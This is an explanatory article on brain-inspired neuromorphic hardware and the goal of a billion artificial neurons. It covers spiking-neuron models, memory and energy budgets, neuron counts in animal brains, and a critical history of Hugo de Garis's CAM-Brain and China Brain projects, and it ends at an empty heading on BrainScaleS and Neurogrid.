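# Brain-inspired hardware projects and the goal of a billion artificial neurons

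## What the projects build and what a billion neurons requires

Neuromorphic hardware means chips and computers organised to copy features of the brain, such as communication by brief electrical pulses and memory located beside computation. Since the early 1990s, several groups have tried to build such machines, or similar ones, large enough to hold networks the size of an animal's brain. A common goal is a billion artificial neurons, which the CAM-Brain project in Kyoto aimed to reach by 2001. Intel's Hala Point and the Chinese machine Darwin Monkey have since passed that number, according to their makers.

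An artificial neuron is a simplified model of a nerve cell. It is a circuit, or a piece of stored state, that combines input signals and produces an output. Building a billion of them can be a modest engineering job or a very hard one, depending mostly on the connections between them, which aren't included in the neuron count.

### What the machines are for

People build these machines for different reasons, and one project often has several. The Manchester researcher Oliver Rhodes, interviewed in *Rebuilding the brain with neuromorphic computing* (Scallan, 2026), said they can be used to run artificial intelligence tasks and to simulate parts of the brain so that scientists can understand it better. A large machine is useful to a neuroscientist if experiments on the model teach something about the animal, which requires realistic wiring and a tolerable speed. Speed is usually measured against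 real time, where one simulated second takes one second to run.

Efficient computing is a separate goal. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, according to Riaz in *Could brain-inspired computers run on the same amount of power*. An ordinary computer can use a substantial share of its energy moving data between the processor and a separate memory, so neuromorphic designers put the memory next to the circuits that use it. They also make the hardware event-driven, so it works only when a signal arrives; Rhodes told Scallan that the Manchester systems put processors to sleep between signals. Riaz expects such chips to work alongside conventional processors, in jobs like low-power cameras and sensors. This goal does not require a billion neurons, since a designer has no reason to add more if a sensor chip can do its job with ten thousand.

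Another aim is to build an artificial mind, which was the purpose of CAM-Brain and still has supporters. Shankar, Pan and colleagues (2025) present neuroscience, neuromorphic hardware and artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities about as broad as a person's) as fields converging on a single research programme. Their survey grew out of a university course and sets out an agenda, so it is good evidence that people still hold this aim, but not that a bigger machine would achieve it. The neuron count matters most for this aim, because builders use the count as a stand-in for the intelligence they hope to get.

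### The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron

Many of the machines use spiking neurons, which send a brief all-or-nothing pulse (a spike) when their accumulated input crosses a threshold. The standard simple version is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. The textbook *Neuronal Dynamics*, in its section *Integrate-And-Fire Models*, derives it by treating the cell membrane as a capacitor that stores charge, in parallel with a resistor through which the charge slowly leaks:

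$$\tau \frac{du}{dt} = -(u - u_{\text{rest}}) + R\,I(t)$$

Here $u$ is the voltage across the membrane, $u_{\text{rest}}$ is its value without input, $I(t)$ is the input current and $R$ is the membrane's resistance. The time constant $\tau$ sets how fast the effect of past input fades, and is around 10 milliseconds for a typical nerve cell. The first term on the right pulls the voltage back towards rest, while the second pushes it up. When $u$ reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and $u$ drops to a reset value. The model leaves out the shape of the spike. A given neuron's spikes all look much the same, so any information they carry must be in whether and when they occur.

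A digital machine advances this equation in small steps. Neuromatch, which runs online courses in computational neuroscience, teaches the Euler method for the purpose: work out the current rate of change, multiply it by the length of the step, and add the result to $u$. Suppose that rest and reset are both 0, the threshold is 1, the time constant is 10 milliseconds, the step is 1 millisecond, and a constant input gives $RI = 1.5$. Each step is then

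$$u_{\text{new}} = u + \tfrac{1}{10}(1.5 - u) = 0.9\,u + 0.15$$

The voltage starts at 0 and rises to 0.150, then 0.285, then 0.407, with the increments shrinking as the leak grows. After ten steps it is 0.977, and the eleventh takes it to 1.029, over the threshold. The neuron fires, the voltage returns to 0 and the cycle repeats, producing about 91 spikes a second. The exact solution crosses the threshold at 10.99 milliseconds, so the coarse steps cause little error here. With a weaker input of $RI = 0.9$, the voltage would level off at 0.9 and the neuron would never fire.

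In a network, a neuron gets most of its input from other neurons, through connections called synapses. Each synapse usually has a stored strength, called its weight. In the simplest scheme, a spike that arrives through a synapse adds the weight to the receiving neuron's voltage, and a negative weight makes that neuron less likely to fire. If the same neuron has no constant input and a synapse of weight 0.45, one spike lifts its voltage to 0.45. Two milliseconds later the voltage has leaked down to 0.36, and a second spike lifts it to 0.81. A third spike after another two milliseconds takes it to 1.11, and the neuron fires. If the spikes came 20 milliseconds apart, the voltage would never get much above 0.51, however many arrived. The neuron therefore responds to spikes that come close together, so a machine that delivers them late can change what the network does.

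A leaky integrate-and-fire neuron takes little computation to simulate. *Darwin3*, a paper on the Chinese neuromorphic chip of that name, reports that one update takes two multiplications and two additions. The model is also crude. Neuromatch points out that it adds up its inputs linearly and that its voltage moves much more slowly near the threshold than a real neuron's does. Programmable chips can run richer models, but these need more instructions per neuron, and a neuron count alone doesn't show which model the builder assumed.

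### How a spike gets from chip to chip

In a brain, a nerve fibre runs from each neuron to its targets. A chip has far too few pins to give each neuron its own wire, so engineers give every neuron a number and send that number whenever the neuron fires. *Point-to-point connectivity between neuromorphic chips using address events* describes packets of log₂(*N*) bits, each identifying one of *N* neurons on a shared channel. Ten bits are enough to identify 1,024 neurons, and a billion neurons need only thirty.

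The packet doesn't need to contain anything else about the spike. Every spike is the same size, and on Manchester's SpiNNaker machine the packet's arrival time serves as the time of the spike (Ostrau, Klarhorst and colleagues, 2022, *Benchmarking Neuromorphic Hardware and Its Energy Expenditure*). Neurons can share a channel because electronics is much faster than biology. A link that carries ten million addresses a second could serve a million neurons that each fire ten times a second, provided they don't all fire at once.

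*Darwin3* describes in detail how one design routes spikes. When a neuron fires, its core looks up the address of the target core and an index number in local memory, and puts both in a packet. Routers pass the packet across a grid of cores and, if necessary, on to a neighbouring chip. The target core uses the index to look up which of its neurons should receive the spike and with what weights. SpiNNaker's packets hold the address of the sending neuron instead. Under both schemes, one packet can trigger many weight additions at its destination. Each addition is a synaptic event, meaning one spike passing through one synapse, and these events make up most of the work in a densely connected network.

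In *A bi-directional Address-Event transceiver block*, Qiao and Indiveri (2019) note that a connection between chips typically needs one parallel bus for input and another for output, which takes a great many pins and a lot of power as systems grow. With 30-bit addresses, the connection to each neighbouring chip would need 60 wires, not counting control signals.

### What counts as one neuron

In the most literal sense, a neuron count is a count of physical circuits. On the BrainScaleS machine in Heidelberg, analog electronics imitates the membrane directly, and each chip has 512 neuron circuits with 220 synapses each. The number of neurons still varies because, according to Ostrau and colleagues, users can join up to 64 circuits into one neuron to give it more connections. The 384 usable chips on a wafer hold 196,608 circuits, which can form about 98,000 neurons with 440 synapses each when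 joined in pairs, or 3,072 neurons with about 14,000 synapses each when joined in groups of 64.

Digital machines mostly rely on time-multiplexing, in which one physical circuit updates many neurons in turn and memory holds their states between updates. IBM's TrueNorth chip gets the 256 neurons in each of its cores this way, according to *Adaptive Extreme Edge Computing for Wearable Devices*, and *BayesianSpikeFusion* describes them as virtual neurons that share a single circuit. The chip's million neurons therefore come from 4,096 neuron circuits. Sharing a circuit works as long as the core updates all its neurons before the next time step is due. For example, a neuron with a 10-millisecond time constant can be updated once every millisecond. A core running at 300 megahertz completes 300,000 clock cycles in that time, so if it has 4,096 neurons, it can spend about 73 cycles on each.

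Announcements usually give a machine's capacity, the most neurons it can hold. The Darwin3 chip has 575 neuron cores with up to 4,096 neurons each, for a published total of 2.35 million. A machine may hold far fewer when it runs a real network. SpiNNaker's software allows at most 255 neurons per core. *GPUs Outperform Current HPC and Neuromorphic Solutions* reports that for one densely connected model of a patch of cortex, SpiNNaker's users put only 80 on each core and ran the model 20 times slower than real time. The paper *Darwin3* leaves the SpiNNaker chips out of its comparison of neuron numbers because they run software on general-purpose processors and their scale depends on how much external memory they have.

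### A billion neurons among animal brains

Researchers make most modern counts of brain cells by dissolving brain tissue in detergent until only a suspension of cell nuclei remains. They then stain the nuclei that belong to neurons, count a sample under a microscope and scale up. In the table below, the figures for the cat, dog and bear come from *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain*, and those for the other animals come from Herculano-Houzel (2011), *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*.

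| Animal | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cerebral cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 71 million | 13 million |
| Rat | 200 million | 31 million |
| Cat | 1.2 billion | 250 million |
| Owl monkey | 1.5 billion | 442 million |
| Dog | 2.3 billion | 528 million |
| Macaque | 6.4 billion | 1.7 billion |
| Brown bear | 9.6 billion | 251 million |
| Human | 86 billion | 16 billion |

A billion neurons is slightly fewer than a cat's brain has and just over one percent of the number in a human's. But most of the cat's neurons, about 943 million, are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain best known for helping to coordinate movement. Only about a fifth are in the cortex. A builder could make the same machine sound more impressive by comparing it to the cortex of a capuchin monkey, which has 1.1 billion neurons according to *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel,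 2009). The whole capuchin brain has 3.7 billion.

Total neuron counts also don't rank animals sensibly by ability. The African elephant has 257 billion neurons, three times the human figure, but Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) found in *The elephant brain in numbers* that 97.5 percent of them are in the cerebellum. The bear in the table has eight times as many neurons as the cat, but both have about the same number in the cortex.

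The usual figure of 86 billion neurons in the human brain is uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced it to a study of four male brains and calculated that such a small sample can only place the average between 73 and 99 billion. A second study used the same technique on the brains of five elderly women and found 61 to 73 billion, and nobody has a good explanation for the gap. Counts for other species often rest on one or two animals. This uncertainty matters little for placing a billion neurons on the scale, since it is tens of percent and a human brain has 60 to 100 times as many neurons.

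### The budget for a billion neurons

The resources that a billion neurons need follow from a few multiplications. Write $N$ for the number of neurons, $k$ for the synapses per neuron, $b$ for the bytes that store one weight, $r$ for the average number of spikes per neuron per second, and $E$ for the energy of one synaptic event. Then

$$\text{weight memory} = Nkb, \qquad \text{events per second} = Nrk, \qquad \text{power} = NrkE$$

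Take a billion neurons with 1,000 synapses each. That makes a trillion synapses, and at 4 bytes per weight they fill 4 terabytes. If each neuron fires 10 times a second, a round figure chosen for the arithmetic, the network produces 10 trillion synaptic events every second of biological time. At 10 picojoules an event (a picojoule is a trillionth of a joule), they draw 100 watts in real time, as much as an old-fashioned light bulb. At 10 nanojoules, a thousand times more, they draw 100 kilowatts. Everything in the budget scales in proportion to the number of synapses:

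| For a billion neurons at 10 spikes a second | 100 synapses each | 1,000 synapses each | 10,000 synapses each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory for weights, at 4 bytes | 0.4 terabytes | 4 terabytes | 40 terabytes |
| Synaptic events per second | 1 trillion | 10 trillion | 100 trillion |
| Weight data read per second | 4 terabytes | 40 terabytes | 400 terabytes |
| Power at 10 picojoules an event | 10 watts | 100 watts | 1 kilowatt |
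| Power at 10 nanojoules an event | 10 kilowatts | 100 kilowatts | 1 megawatt |

The right-hand column is the relevant one for modelling cortex. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* uses figures of 92,000 neurons and close to a billion synapses per cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, or roughly 10,000 synapses per neuron. A machine with a billion neurons and 100 synapses per neuron has as many neurons as a large brain but only about one percent of the synapses.

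The neurons themselves need far less memory than the synaptic weights. If each neuron needs 16 bytes for its voltage and a few other variables, a billion of them take 16 gigabytes, or 0.4 percent of the memory for weights in the middle column. A builder can therefore add neurons with little extra memory by giving each one few synapses, so synapses per neuron is the first thing to check when two machines are described as similar in size.

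Designers can reduce memory use by storing less precise weights. TrueNorth uses 1-bit weights, and Darwin3 offers a choice from 1 to 16 bits. Using 1 bit would cut the 4 terabytes to 125 gigabytes, but a weight that can only be on or off leaves little room for gradual learning. The machine must also store where each synapse leads, and a full 30-bit address would nearly double the original 4 bytes per synapse. *Darwin3* describes ways to avoid this, such as storing only the first neuron and the number of neurons when the targets are in a row. These methods work best on regular wiring, so they would probably save less memory on the irregular wiring of real cortex.

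Traffic between chips looks lighter. A billion neurons firing 10 times a second send 10 billion packets a second, which at 30 bits each comes to 300 gigabits a second across the whole machine. The true load is higher, since a packet may cross several links and a neuron's targets may sit on several chips. Traffic inside the chips is heavier because each synaptic event has to fetch a weight, which adds up to 40 terabytes a second in the middle column. This internal traffic is the best argument for putting memory beside computation.

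Event-driven operation saves work by skipping idle synapses. With 1,000 synapses each carrying 10 spikes a second, a neuron receives about ten spikes every millisecond, so it is hardly ever idle. But each synapse carries a spike in only about one millisecond out of a hundred. For a billion neurons, hardware that went through every weight at every 1-millisecond step would do a quadrillion operations a second instead of 10 trillion.

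The two energy figures in the table are close to those of real chips. *Darwin3* lists 11.3 nanojoules per synaptic event for the original SpiNNaker chip, 10 picojoules for a test version of its successor, 26 picojoules for TrueNorth and 5.47 picojoules for the Darwin3 chip itself. These are best treated as figures for favourable conditions. *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker* cites an earlier measurement of about 20 nanojoules on SpiNNaker, including the board's baseline power, but reports 5.9 microjoules for the cortex model it tested, nearly 300 times as much. At that rate, 10 trillion events would take 59 megajoules for each simulated second.

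Biological brains use far less power. *Devices, Functions, and Applications of Artificial Neuromorphic Visual Systems* gives estimates for the human brain of 1 to 100 femtojoules per synaptic event, which would put 10 trillion events a second at between 0.01 and 1 watt. Herculano-Houzel's calculation from glucose consumption falls in the same range, with a mammalian brain of a billion neurons using about 6 kilocalories a day, or 0.3 watts. The 100 watts of the efficient case is about 340 times that, and the 100 kilowatts about 340,000 times. Ostrau and colleagues scaled up their own measurements to a whole human brain and found the systems they tested at least ten thousand times less efficient than the brain. They expected modern chip fabrication to narrow the gap to between a hundred and a thousand times.

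## CAM-Brain: the plan to evolve a billion-neuron brain by 2001

Hugo de Garis started the CAM-Brain project in 1993 at ATR, a research institute near Kyoto, with the aim of building an artificial brain of a billion neurons by 2001. In a 1995 abstract, he put a thousand neurons about a year away and a million within five years. Memory and energy limit any machine with a billion neurons, but de Garis was more worried about who would design the wiring. In *"CAM-Brain" ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project* (1996), he argued that a billion-neuron brain was probably too complex for people to design, but that they could still evolve one. Evolution needs only a score for how well a network does its job, so the builders don't have to understand how the network works, and de Garis accepted that they probably wouldn't.

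The idea grew out of small-scale successes. De Garis and Korkin (2001), in *An artificial brain*, describe how de Garis first evolved a neural network that made a pair of simulated stick legs walk. He then created Lizzy, a simulated four-legged animal with a separate network for each behaviour, such as turning left or pecking at food. Each new network slowed the simulation, which became impractical with more than about a dozen. De Garis concluded that he needed special hardware that could evolve thousands of networks.

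### Growing a network and breeding the best

CAM stands for cellular automata machine. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each in one of a fixed set of states. All the cells update together at each tick of a clock, and a cell's new state depends only on its current state and those of its immediate neighbours. In de Garis's two-dimensional version, for example, one rule turns a cell from state 1 to state 5 if the cell on its left is in state 5 and its other three neighbours are in state 2. Rules like this move a 5 along a row by one cell per tick, so it acts as a signal.

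A network began as a short trail, three cells wide, with signals running down the middle. When a growth signal reached the end, it made the trail extend, turn left or right, or split in one of three ways. Some trails acted as axons, which carry signals away from a neuron, and others as dendrites, which carry signals towards one. A synapse formed wherever an axon and a dendrite collided.

Once growth had finished, the same trails carried neural signals, with values from −240 to +240. A signal kept its strength along the axon, then weakened steadily with distance after crossing the synapse. Synapses closer to the receiving neuron therefore had larger weights. Signals that met on a dendrite added together.

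De Garis wrote the rules by hand, and they never changed. Evolution changed the sequence of growth signals, which served as the chromosome in a genetic algorithm. A genetic algorithm starts with a population of random chromosomes and gives each a score, called its fitness. It discards the worst and copies the best with random changes (mutations), sometimes combining parts of two parents. To score a chromosome, the computer grew the network, sent signals through it and compared the output with the desired one. It repeated the cycle of scoring and copying for as many generations as the user wanted.

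The two-dimensional simulation was ready in the summer of 1994. De Garis used it to evolve a network with many synapses, one with a constant output, an oscillator, and a simple retina of 16 neurons that could output the velocity of a moving line. The oscillator took a full day to evolve on a workstation, and the retina took longer.

### The 1996 extrapolation

On that workstation, growing and testing one network of four neurons took 6.6 minutes. A run with 10 chromosomes and 100 generations needed 1,000 of these trials, or 4.6 days. MIT's CAM-8, a special-purpose machine that cost about $40,000, updated 200 million cells a second. De Garis estimated that it would finish the same run in 50 seconds.

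The estimates for larger networks all follow from one formula:

$$\text{time} = \frac{P \times G \times T \times C}{M \times R}$$

Here $P$ is the population (10), $G$ the number of generations (100), and $T$ the clock ticks needed to grow and test one network (1,000). $C$ is the number of cells, $M$ the number of machines, and $R$ the cell updates per second on each machine. De Garis allowed about 25,000 cells per neuron in three dimensions, which gives these figures:

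| Neurons | Cells | Machines | Time to evolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 million | 10 CAM-8s | 8 minutes |
| 1,000 | 25 million | 10 CAM-8s | 3.5 hours |
| 1 million | 25 billion | 10 CAM-8s | 5 months |
| 1 million | 25 billion | 10 machines of 2001 | 13.6 hours |
| 1 billion | 25 trillion | 10 machines of 2001 | 19 months |
| 1 billion | 25 trillion | 100 machines of 2001 | 2 months |

The machine of 2001 didn't exist yet, so De Garis estimated its speed. He assumed that the speed and density of electronics would each double every two years for eight years, a 16-fold increase in each. Multiplying the two increases, he estimated that the machine would be 256 times as fast as the CAM-8, at 51 billion updates a second.

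The arithmetic is correct, but the assumptions are generous. De Garis was writing in December 1995, so eight years would have taken him to the end of 2003. Six years of doubling, to the end of 2001, gives a factor of only 64, and the 19 months become about six years. Even on the original figures, the 19 months could start only once the new machine was ready, so the brain would have missed 2001 unless somebody paid for many more machines.

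A more serious problem is that $P$, $G$ and $T$ stay the same however large the network is. A network of a billion neurons would be evolved in the same 1,000 trials as a network of four, and de Garis gave no reason to think that would be enough. The 1,000 ticks can't be enough for a single network of that size, because a cube of 25 trillion cells is about 29,000 cells along each edge and a signal moves at most one cell per tick. In the time allowed for growing and testing the whole network, a signal would get only about a thirtieth of the way across.

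These objections are somewhat weaker if the brain consists of many small networks that evolve separately, as de Garis intended, because computing time then grows in proportion to the number of networks. But somebody has to decide what each network should do, and at 40 neurons per network, a billion neurons would require 25 million networks. De Garis did warn that the estimates were lower bounds and left out human thinking time.

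A thousand trials also turned out to be too few for a small network. By the end of the decade the group allowed up to 60,000 trials for a network of at most 1,152 neurons. With 60 times as many trials, the 19 months would become 93 years.

### From 160,000 rules to one-bit signals

The number of rules became an obstacle, because trails could collide in many ways and each kind of collision needed its own rules. De Garis reduced the possibilities by confining the trails to a coarse grid and making all signals advance in step, but the two-dimensional version still took 11,000 hand-written rules. It was also unsuitable for building brains, because trails on a flat surface can't cross and neurons can't reach distant targets.

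In three dimensions the trails could pass over and under one another, but the number of rules had exceeded 160,000 by April 1996. Each rule also had to work in 24 orientations, for a total of nearly 4 million. (De Garis and Korkin later gave the number of three-dimensional rules as over 60,000, but the 1996 figure is probably better, since de Garis was writing the rules at the time.) The CAM-8 looked up its rules in a table with 65,536 entries, which could hold the two-dimensional rules (about 45,000 with their rotations) but was far too small for the three-dimensional ones. The group wanted to build the rules directly into the logic of a chip for speed, but there were too many.

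So the group adopted a much simpler model called CoDi, short for "collect and distribute". In *ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial Brains*, de Garis, Korkin and Shimohara (2000) describe how each evolved network, which they call a module, grows in a cube of 24 × 24 × 24 cells (13,824 in total). All the cells start out blank except for a few neurons. Each cell holds six growth bits from the chromosome, one for each face.

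The neurons send growth signals into the blank cells beside them. A blank cell that gets a signal becomes part of an axon or a dendrite and passes the signal on in the directions that its six bits allow. The axons and dendrites are one cell wide instead of three, and they grow until they fill the available space.

When the module runs, every signal is a single bit. An axon cell takes a signal from one neighbour and copies it to the other five, while a dendrite cell collects signals from five neighbours and passes the result to the sixth. The neuron has a small counter. An arriving spike adds or subtracts 1, depending on which face it comes through, and the neuron fires when the counter passes a threshold, usually 2.

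This is cruder than the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, since the counter has no leak and the inputs have signs but no graded weights. Space also limits the number of connections. Only one cell in each block of 12 can be a neuron, so at the maximum of 1,152 neurons, each has an average of 11 other cells for its axons and dendrites. Each synapse uses one of an axon cell's five output faces and one of a dendrite cell's five input faces. The average therefore can't exceed about 27 synapses per neuron, whereas neurons in mammalian cortex have thousands.

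Each module outputs only 0s and 1s, so the group also needed a way to compare that output with a smooth target curve. In its method, each spike adds a short fixed series of values to a curve, and values that fall on the same tick are summed. In a worked example the series is 1, 4, 9, 5, −2, so two spikes on consecutive ticks produce the curve 1, 5, 13, 14, 3, −2. The module's fitness depends on how far this curve is from the target.

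### The CAM-Brain Machine

The new model was simple enough to build into hardware. The project team expected a machine by the summer of 1997, according to its message *"CAM-Brain Machine (CBM)" Contract Signed!*, which Leitl (1997) forwarded to a mailing list. Korkin's Colorado company, Genobyte, delivered the machine to ATR in May 1999, and researchers began using it that December.

The CAM-Brain Machine had 72 field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose logic circuits users can rewire after manufacture. Each chip held 192 cells, so the machine held 13,824 cells, exactly one module. All the cells updated at once, between 8.25 and 11 million times a second, for a total of 114 to 152 billion cell updates a second. This was two to three times the 51 billion that de Garis had forecast for a single machine in 2001, but much less than the 512 billion for the ten machines in the 19-month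 estimate.

The machine ran a whole brain by time-multiplexing this hardware. It loaded a module, fed in the spikes that other modules had sent it, ran it for a while, saved the output and moved on to the next module. The number of neurons depended on how many modules fitted in memory. The original design held 32,768 modules of up to 1,152 neurons each, or 37.7 million neurons in total. *CoDi Technique* (Buller, Chodakowski and colleagues, 1999) reports that the limit had risen to 64,640 modules and 74.5 million neurons by November 1999. The machine still had 72 chips, so a full brain ran at about half the speed.

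That speed matters because the brain was supposed to control a robot. De Garis and colleagues wanted each module to run for 50 to 100 ticks at a time, 10 to 20 times a second, which requires at least 500 ticks a second. The machine could run 10,000 modules at 800 to 1,100 ticks a second, but all 64,640 at fewer than 150. Although De Garis and Korkin described the 75-million-neuron brain as fast enough for real-time control, it did not meet this standard.

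De Garis and colleagues wrote that the target of a billion neurons was still reachable "if we really want", and they may have been right about capacity. By the same arithmetic, that many neurons would have needed about 868,000 modules and some 26 times the memory of the original design. Each module would then have run for only about 10 to 13 ticks a second, far too slowly for a robot.

### One second per module, half an hour per idea

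The group advertised that the machine could evolve a module in about a second. A full run took up to 60,000 trials of up to 1,000 ticks each on 13,824 cells, or up to 829 billion cell updates. At 114 to 152 billion updates a second, that many updates would take 5.5 to 7.3 seconds. The machine could run 8,000 to 11,000 trials of that length in one second, so the claim could hold for a smaller run, such as a population of 100 over 100 generations.

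Even that took longer on the real machine. *Early experiments on the CAM-Brain Machine (CBM)* (De Garis, De Penning and colleagues, 2001) gives "a few seconds" for a run of that size. *The CAM-Brain Machine (CBM)* (De Garis and Korkin, 2002) also changed the wording, and its subtitle has a module evolving "in seconds". The exaggeration made little practical difference, because the new machine was still hundreds of times faster than the CAM-8, which needed 69 minutes for 829 billion updates.

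At seven seconds each, 32,768 modules would take less than three days of computing, but the human work would take far longer. For every module, somebody had to decide its purpose, choose its input signals, write down the target output and specify its links to other modules. De Garis and colleagues allowed half an hour of thought per module, which comes to about 16,400 hours, or eight person-years at 2,000 hours a year. They expected four people to do it in two years. De Garis and Korkin estimated that the larger brain of 64,000 modules would take 16 people two years, about twice the full-time work that half an hour per module implies.

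Half an hour looks optimistic because it leaves no time for modules that fail to evolve, or for finding out why modules that work separately don't work together. If each module took a working day, 32,768 of them would take about 131 person-years. Even at half an hour per module, a brain of a billion neurons would take 217 person-years. The 1996 extrapolation did not include this labor, which faster chips would not have reduced.

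### What the modules could do

The group published results for several evolved modules. Buller and colleagues evolved the memory unit and the frequency converter in this table, and de Garis and colleagues evolved the others. All of them evolved in software simulations of the CoDi model, not on the machine.

| Module | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or | Fire when exactly one of two inputs is active | 240 points out of 256 |
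| Timer | Stay silent for 30 ticks, fire for 20, stay silent for 20 | Perfect score |
| Multiple timer | Alternate between silence and firing in five blocks, over 110 ticks | 104 ticks correct |
| Switchable module | Fire often, but seldom when a second input is on | 42 more spikes in 90 ticks with the switch off |
| Pattern detector | Tell a signal with 3-tick pulses from one with 5-tick pulses | 48 more spikes in 90 ticks for the 3-tick pulses |
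| Line-motion detector | Respond to a moving line but not to random dots | 35 more spikes for the line |
| Frequency converter | Wait longer before firing when input spikes come less often | 0.974 out of 1 on the training examples |
| Memory unit | Start firing after four spikes on one input and stop after four on another | 1.0 out of 1 on 32 new examples |

Some of these modules evolved quickly. The exclusive-or module took about 20 generations with a population of 15. It fell 16 points short of a perfect score, mostly because signals need several ticks to cross the module. The results show that one-bit networks could evolve to do simple jobs, which wasn't obvious in advance. But an exclusive-or takes only a handful of logic gates, so these results are unremarkable for a network with hundreds of neurons.

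Several of the tests were also narrow. The pattern detector only had to separate the two signals used to evolve it, and nobody reported trying it on others. De Garis and colleagues compared the line-motion detector to cells in the visual part of a cat's brain that respond to lines at a particular angle, which the neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found. But in this test the module had to distinguish lines from random dots, not from lines at other angles, so it might respond to any orderly input.

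The memory unit has the best evidence, because Buller and colleagues tested it on examples they had not used to evolve it. It also reacted properly to three spikes in a row and almost properly to two, but ignored a single spike.

De Garis and Korkin also reported another limit, on how much one module could do. A module evolved to follow an arbitrary curve did so fairly well for a while and then drifted away. They used "evolvable capacity" to mean how much a single module can learn to do through evolution. Longer behaviours would need several modules taking turns, which would add to the number of modules that people have to specify. Other ideas in the technical report were still plans, including a dozen or so modules to recognise handwritten capitals and modules that could learn by conditioning, as Pavlov's dogs did.

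### A kitten for the brain to control

To show its artificial brain at work, the group designed a life-sized robot kitten called Robokoneko, Japanese for "robot child cat". It was to be about 25 centimetres long, with 23 motors, a camera, microphones and a radio link to the machine that held its brain. De Garis and colleagues said they chose a kitten to attract media attention, which would help them get funding after 2001. Bashor (1999) reported in *Robot To Demonstrate Evolvable Neural Network Hardware* that de Garis expected to see the kitten on the laboratory floor within a couple of years. It would count as a success if it could keep an average person amused for half an hour.

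Two months later, when McLennan (1999) reviewed the project for a university course in *Building Artificial Brains*, no physical kitten existed. Evolving its movements was hard because a real robot can't try out 60,000 candidate modules in a reasonable time. A detailed simulation was also too slow, so the group used a simplified model made of blocks to evolve modules for walking, veering left, bowing, stretching and a few other movements. The group planned to adapt these movements to the detailed simulation and then to a real robot, but McLennan thought it was not yet clear whether that would work. Relying on simulation also meant that the movement modules would evolve at the speed of ordinary software, which the special hardware was supposed to avoid. The group called this a necessary evil and expected such modules to be a very small share of the total. In 2001, de Garis and Korkin estimated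 that a working kitten was still about two years away.

### How the project ended

De Garis left ATR in February 2000 for Starlab, a private research laboratory in Brussels. ATR's project closed on 28 February 2001, according to the biographical article *Hugo de Garis*. De Garis blames the failure at Starlab on money and personal quarrels in an account preserved in a mailing-list post by Broderick (2002), *the exciting and dismal life of Hugo de Garis*.

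Starlab bought a CAM-Brain Machine for half a million dollars and received it in the summer of 2000. The building had poor air-conditioning, and switching the machine on often cut off the power. It worked properly after a move to a larger building, but by then, de Garis thought, the head of Starlab had decided it was a dud. Starlab never paid the full price. The machine's hardware designer, who could update it over the internet, eventually switched it off. De Garis hoped a loan would settle the debt, but Starlab went bankrupt in 2001.

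De Garis saw the machine running for only about a month in total, and described watching it evolve modules within seconds as breathtaking. Four machines existed, one in Japan, two in Europe and one with the designer in the United States. By 2002, de Garis supposed that those in Japan and Europe were sitting unused.

This account is one side of a bitter dispute. De Garis had $100,000 invested in Starlab and was no longer on speaking terms with the designer. The account plausibly explains why the work stopped when it did. It can't explain why the project fell short of a billion neurons, because the group had already settled on about 40 million by the end of 1998, well before Starlab bought a machine.

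Critics had doubts about the approach that more money wouldn't have removed. McLennan pointed out that the group considered a module of about a thousand neurons far too complex for people to design, yet expected people to design the connections among 32,000 such modules, which is a much harder job. McLennan found it odd that nobody seemed to have considered evolving those connections too. The review was friendly overall, and McLennan gave the group the benefit of the doubt because it had overcome serious obstacles before.

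Buller and colleagues expected harsher criticism. They admitted that conventional neural networks could already read handwriting and drive cars, while CoDi could only turn a frequency into a delay or work as a simple memory, but they replied that the Wright brothers' first aeroplane had also compared badly with a train, and that CoDi systems could grow almost without limit. The comparison is weak because the Wright brothers' aeroplane had flown, while the group had yet to show that a large number of modules could work together as a brain.

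Even de Garis made the plan conditional on better modules. The 2001 paper on the first hardware experiments says that single modules must evolve well enough before anyone can build a brain from them. *Evolvability limits* (de Garis, 2002) repeats the point for a new neural model and a second-generation machine. De Garis and colleagues acknowledged that limiting signals to one bit may have held the modules back. A richer model would have needed different hardware anyway, because Xilinx had stopped making the chips that the machine used. The bankruptcy came before anybody could test a large brain, so it isn't certain that one would have failed. But the researchers were still working out what single modules could do, and nobody had answered McLennan's objection about connecting thousands of them.

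### The China Brain Project

De Garis moved to Utah State University and tried again with cheaper equipment. In *MULTI-MOD*, de Garis and Batty (2004) presented software for running a brain of 10,000 evolved modules on a personal computer. A larger attempt followed at Xiamen University in China, with about 20 people and a budget of 10.5 million yuan for 2008 to 2011. In the project's first report, *The China-Brain Project*, de Garis, Zhou and colleagues set a target of 10,000 to 50,000 modules instead of a billion neurons. The plan still relied on human "brain architects" to connect the modules.

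The project used a new network model in which each neuron connects to only some of the others. This made it practical to input a whole picture of 60 by 60 pixels, which needs 10,800 input neurons because each pixel has three colour values. To make a face detector, the group took five photographs of each of six people. It evolved a network to respond to three photographs of one person and to reject three photographs of each of two others. The network then recognised the other two photographs of the first person. In a similar test, a shoe detector rejected faces in about 95 percent of cases.

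These were more useful tasks than the CoDi timers, and the group tested the networks on new pictures. But the face test used very few photographs, and telling a shoe from a face is easy compared with picking out one object among thousands.

For the body, the group bought a walking robot called NAO from the French company Aldebaran for about $20,000. They decided to use the robot's own movement software instead of evolving control for its 25 motors. This was a considerable retreat, because de Garis had first thought of evolving brains after evolving a pair of walking legs. Evolved modules would still handle recognition and some of the decisions.

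When the first report appeared, the group had not yet written the software for connecting modules. It planned brains of 10 to 100 modules for the second year and tens of thousands by the end of 2011. In a later chapter in *The China Brain Project*, de Garis (2010) moved the evolution to a desktop supercomputer and still said the brain would "eventually" contain the thousands of pattern recognisers. He retired in late 2010, a year before the project was due to finish. Singularity Weblog's *Hugo de Garis on AI* later introduced him as the laboratory's former director, who "was building" China's first artificial brain there. Nobody seems to have published a report of a finished brain.

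## BrainScaleS and Neurogrid: neurons as analog circuits

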